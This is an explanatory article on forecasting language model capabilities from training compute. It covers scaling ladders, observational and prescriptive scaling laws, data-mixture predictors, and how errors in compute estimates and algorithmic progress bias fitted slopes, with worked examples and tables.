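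Marin's largest model so far has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. Pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, with N as the active parameters. 虎嗅's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a ladder of four smaller models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, which used about 1% of the final run's compute.

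The forecast for this run was a score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. Marin updated the data mixture partway through and lengthened the context from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. A lower bound is a weaker test than a point forecast, since any better result is consistent with it. The result also can't be used to separate an error in the scaling law from the effect of these changes.

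### Capability factors from published models

Comparing models from different dates can make compute look harmful. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base model, with a tenth of the compute, beats an earlier 32-billion-parameter Marin model on the benchmarks the team had used to launch the earlier model. A line through the two models' scores plotted against compute would slope downward, but that isn't evidence that more compute made the earlier model worse.

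Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with such differences by giving each model family its own conversion from compute to capability. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, math, programming, truthfulness and other languages. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models.

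Three such factors explained about 97% of the variation, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to math and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within each model family, the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

The method has two equations. For a model from family f with training compute C,

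S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

log-odds of an error on a new task = β·S + α

S is the list of factor values. θ_f sets how much the family gains from more compute, and ν_f sets its starting level. The constants α and β are specific to the task and shared by all families, so they can be fitted using models trained on different data.

Suppose two families each gain one unit on the first factor for every tenfold increase in compute, but family B is always half a unit ahead of family A. B then needs 3.2 times less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose also that A has models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and B has models at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. A single line fitted to all six has a slope of 1.15 instead of 1. Fitting each family separately recovers the true slope.

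Ruan and colleagues used the second equation to predict performance on tasks that are harder to study with one family of models. They fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks that take many steps. They also used models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict the benefits of techniques such as letting a model reason step by step. Evaluating 10 to 20 well-chosen models was enough to reproduce many of the results. The team registered its fits so that others could test them on later models.

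However, the GPT-4 prediction started from GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. It shows that some abilities predict others, which is useful when agent tests are slow or expensive, but it doesn't forecast an untrained model. Forecasting one requires the first equation, and therefore θ_f and ν_f for the model's family. A developer can estimate these from smaller models trained with the same recipe, but an outsider has to guess them for a new family.

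### Attainable scores for a given budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead ask how high scores get among models built with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from a public leaderboard, and ran over 2,000 new ones. Most of these models had been through post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

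For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below. The fitting method penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the scores. Allowing 2% of the models to lie above the curve makes it less sensitive to outliers than a line through the record scores.

They split the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. The table gives the estimated attainable scores at 10^24 FLOP and how well each curve fit the next period.

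| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition math | 54% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

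"Stable" means that the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because the share can't be more than 2 points too high, and a share 2 points too low means that twice as many models as intended beat the curve. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curves and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute helped, but much of the agreement arises because few models in any period are near the top.

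The attainable score on a benchmark can look stable from one quarter to the next and still change a lot over several years. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the beginning and end of their data. Part of this increase may come from compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more tokens.

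Post-training explains some of the difference between benchmarks. Base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Better post-training can therefore raise math scores without more pretraining compute. The old curves still held on most tasks for newer models that were not on the leaderboard, with the main exceptions again in math.

These tests don't show how well the curves forecast larger models, because Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolation by comparing periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. The curves also describe what the best post-trained models achieved, and a typical new model will score lower. They are mainly useful for checking whether a target score is realistic for a given budget.

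### Data features as predictors

Giving every family its own constants accounts for differences in data without identifying them. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to measure these differences directly. They collected details of 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The details included architectural features and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data. They then trained regression models to predict scores on 12 benchmarks.

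Few developers release their full training data, so Liu and colleagues also inferred its contents from text the models generated. They gave each model only a marker for the start of a text, let it generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages, and used another language model to sort them by type. For models with known training data, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the real share of web data.

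Adding these features improved predictions on every benchmark, by a relative 3% to 28% over using model size and token count alone. If this means a reduction in error, an average error of 5 points would fall to between 3.6 and 4.9, so most of the predictive power still came from size and token count. Training data with 15% to 25% code seemed to give the best balance between language and programming tasks, and models trained on more web data tended to score lower on truthfulness.

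These are correlations, and 92 models is a small sample for separating the effects of so many features. Developers who choose their data carefully probably also tune their optimizers carefully, so some of the apparent effect of data could come from better tuning. Liu and colleagues also excluded mixture-of-experts models, so their results may not apply to designs like Marin's recent ones.

A controlled experiment can avoid this confusion by varying only the data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin sorted its training text into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five levels of quality. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the weight given to each group. This gives much better evidence about what causes the scores to change,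 but the best mixture for small models may not be the best for a large one.

### Errors in estimated compute

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as hardware, training time and price. Random errors in these estimates flatten the slope of a line fitted to scores against compute, because they spread the points out along the compute axis without changing the scores.

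If V is the variance of the true log compute and v is the variance of the errors, then on average

fitted slope = true slope × V/(V + v)

Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1.0 in log10 compute (a factor of ten) and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 (a factor of two). The fitted slope is then 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92 times the true slope, or about 8% too low. The same errors lower the slope more when the true values are closer together.

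| Spread of true log10 compute | Typical error | Fitted slope as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |

A fit to a few recent frontier models, all with similar budgets, can therefore underestimate the effect of compute by half. Adding more models with the same spread of budgets makes the fitted line more precise but no less biased. Including models with much less compute reduces the bias, provided they follow the same trend.

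The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, but Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone must have used less.

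Compute is easier to estimate for open models, whose size and token count are public, than for closed frontier models. This uneven error can change the slope of the fitted line, whereas overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would only shift the line sideways. Suppose one model used 10^23 FLOP and another used 10^26, and an outsider gets the first right but puts the second at 3 × 10^26. The line between them is then 14% too flat. The outsider also underestimates how efficient the second developer's methods are, because the model reached its score with a third of the assumed compute.

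### Improvement over time

Newer models tend to use more compute, but they also benefit from better algorithms and data. A line fitted to models from several years is therefore too steep, because it includes the gains from algorithms and data as well as those from compute.

To estimate the size of this bias, assume that the compute of frontier models grows fourfold a year. *AI's* progress in efficiency is harder to measure, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Together, these have the same effect as increasing compute 24-fold a year with a fixed recipe. At fourfold growth, a tenfold increase in compute takes 1.66 years, and efficiency improves about 20-fold in that time. The fitted line attributes the whole 200-fold gain to the tenfold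 increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, the apparent return is too large by a factor of

log 24 / log 4 = 2.3

This bias is far larger than the 8% from random errors in compute. It works in the opposite direction, but the two would cancel only by coincidence.

The size of the bias depends on which estimate of efficiency gains is used. At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold from 2019 to 2025 and better model recipes 3.7-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year combined if the two gains multiply. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. That estimate includes gains from post-training. The same paper quotes an older estimate of threefold a year for pretraining from 2012 to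 2023.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Apparent return on compute, relative to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data and models combined | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Older estimate for 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.3 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 4.0 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that software progress is several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Kaplan, who can see one company's real compute figures, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The sixfold estimate is consistent with this, since it attributes 56% of the combined growth, on a logarithmic scale, to efficiency.

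The calculation assumes that compute rises steadily with release date, as it roughly does among record-setting models. Including small models weakens this correlation. Suppose releases are spread evenly over three years, and log10 compute varies around the fourfold-a-year trend with a standard deviation of 1.0. If efficiency grows sixfold a year at every model size, the fitted return is 28% too large, compared with 130% when the fit includes only frontier models.

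Including the release date in the fit can remove the bias if compute and efficiency act separately, but they may not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large models more than small ones. In one hypothetical example, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a conventional model at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. Scaling up the mixture of experts between those budgets gives 11% more progress per tenfold increase in compute than scaling up the conventional model. That extra progress requires both the new method and the larger budget, so a fit with separate terms for date and compute can't assign it correctly. For the same reason, experiments at 10^19 FLOP may underestimate how much algorithms have improved for frontier models.

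### What this means for forecasts on a compute axis

The line through past frontier models can give a good forecast if compute and efficiency keep growing at their old rates. It goes wrong when one rate changes without the other. The next table continues the example, in which compute grew fourfold and efficiency sixfold a year. Progress is measured in powers of ten of compute with a fixed recipe, so 1.00 is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

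| What happens next | True progress | Forecast from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold and efficiency 6-fold | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Compute grows 2-fold and efficiency 6-fold | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| Compute stays the same and efficiency grows 6-fold | 0.78 | 0 |
| Compute grows 10-fold with the same recipe | 1.00 | 2.29 |

A developer deciding whether to train a model ten times as large with today's methods is in the last case. The line through published models would overestimate the gain by more than a factor of two, while a ladder built with the current recipe would give an unbiased estimate if its formula holds. Someone estimating the effect of a compute limit is in the second or third case, where the same line overstates how effective the limit would be.

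The second and third cases also assume that efficiency keeps improving without more compute. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If less compute means slower algorithmic progress, the true figures would be lower and the line's forecast might be more accurate. We can't tell from the published models whether it does, because compute and efficiency rose together throughout the period they cover.

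Rates of improvement can also change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's losses have improved faster since early 2026. Without figures for the compute behind each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Even a forecast that correctly predicted OpenAI's compute could have missed the acceleration.
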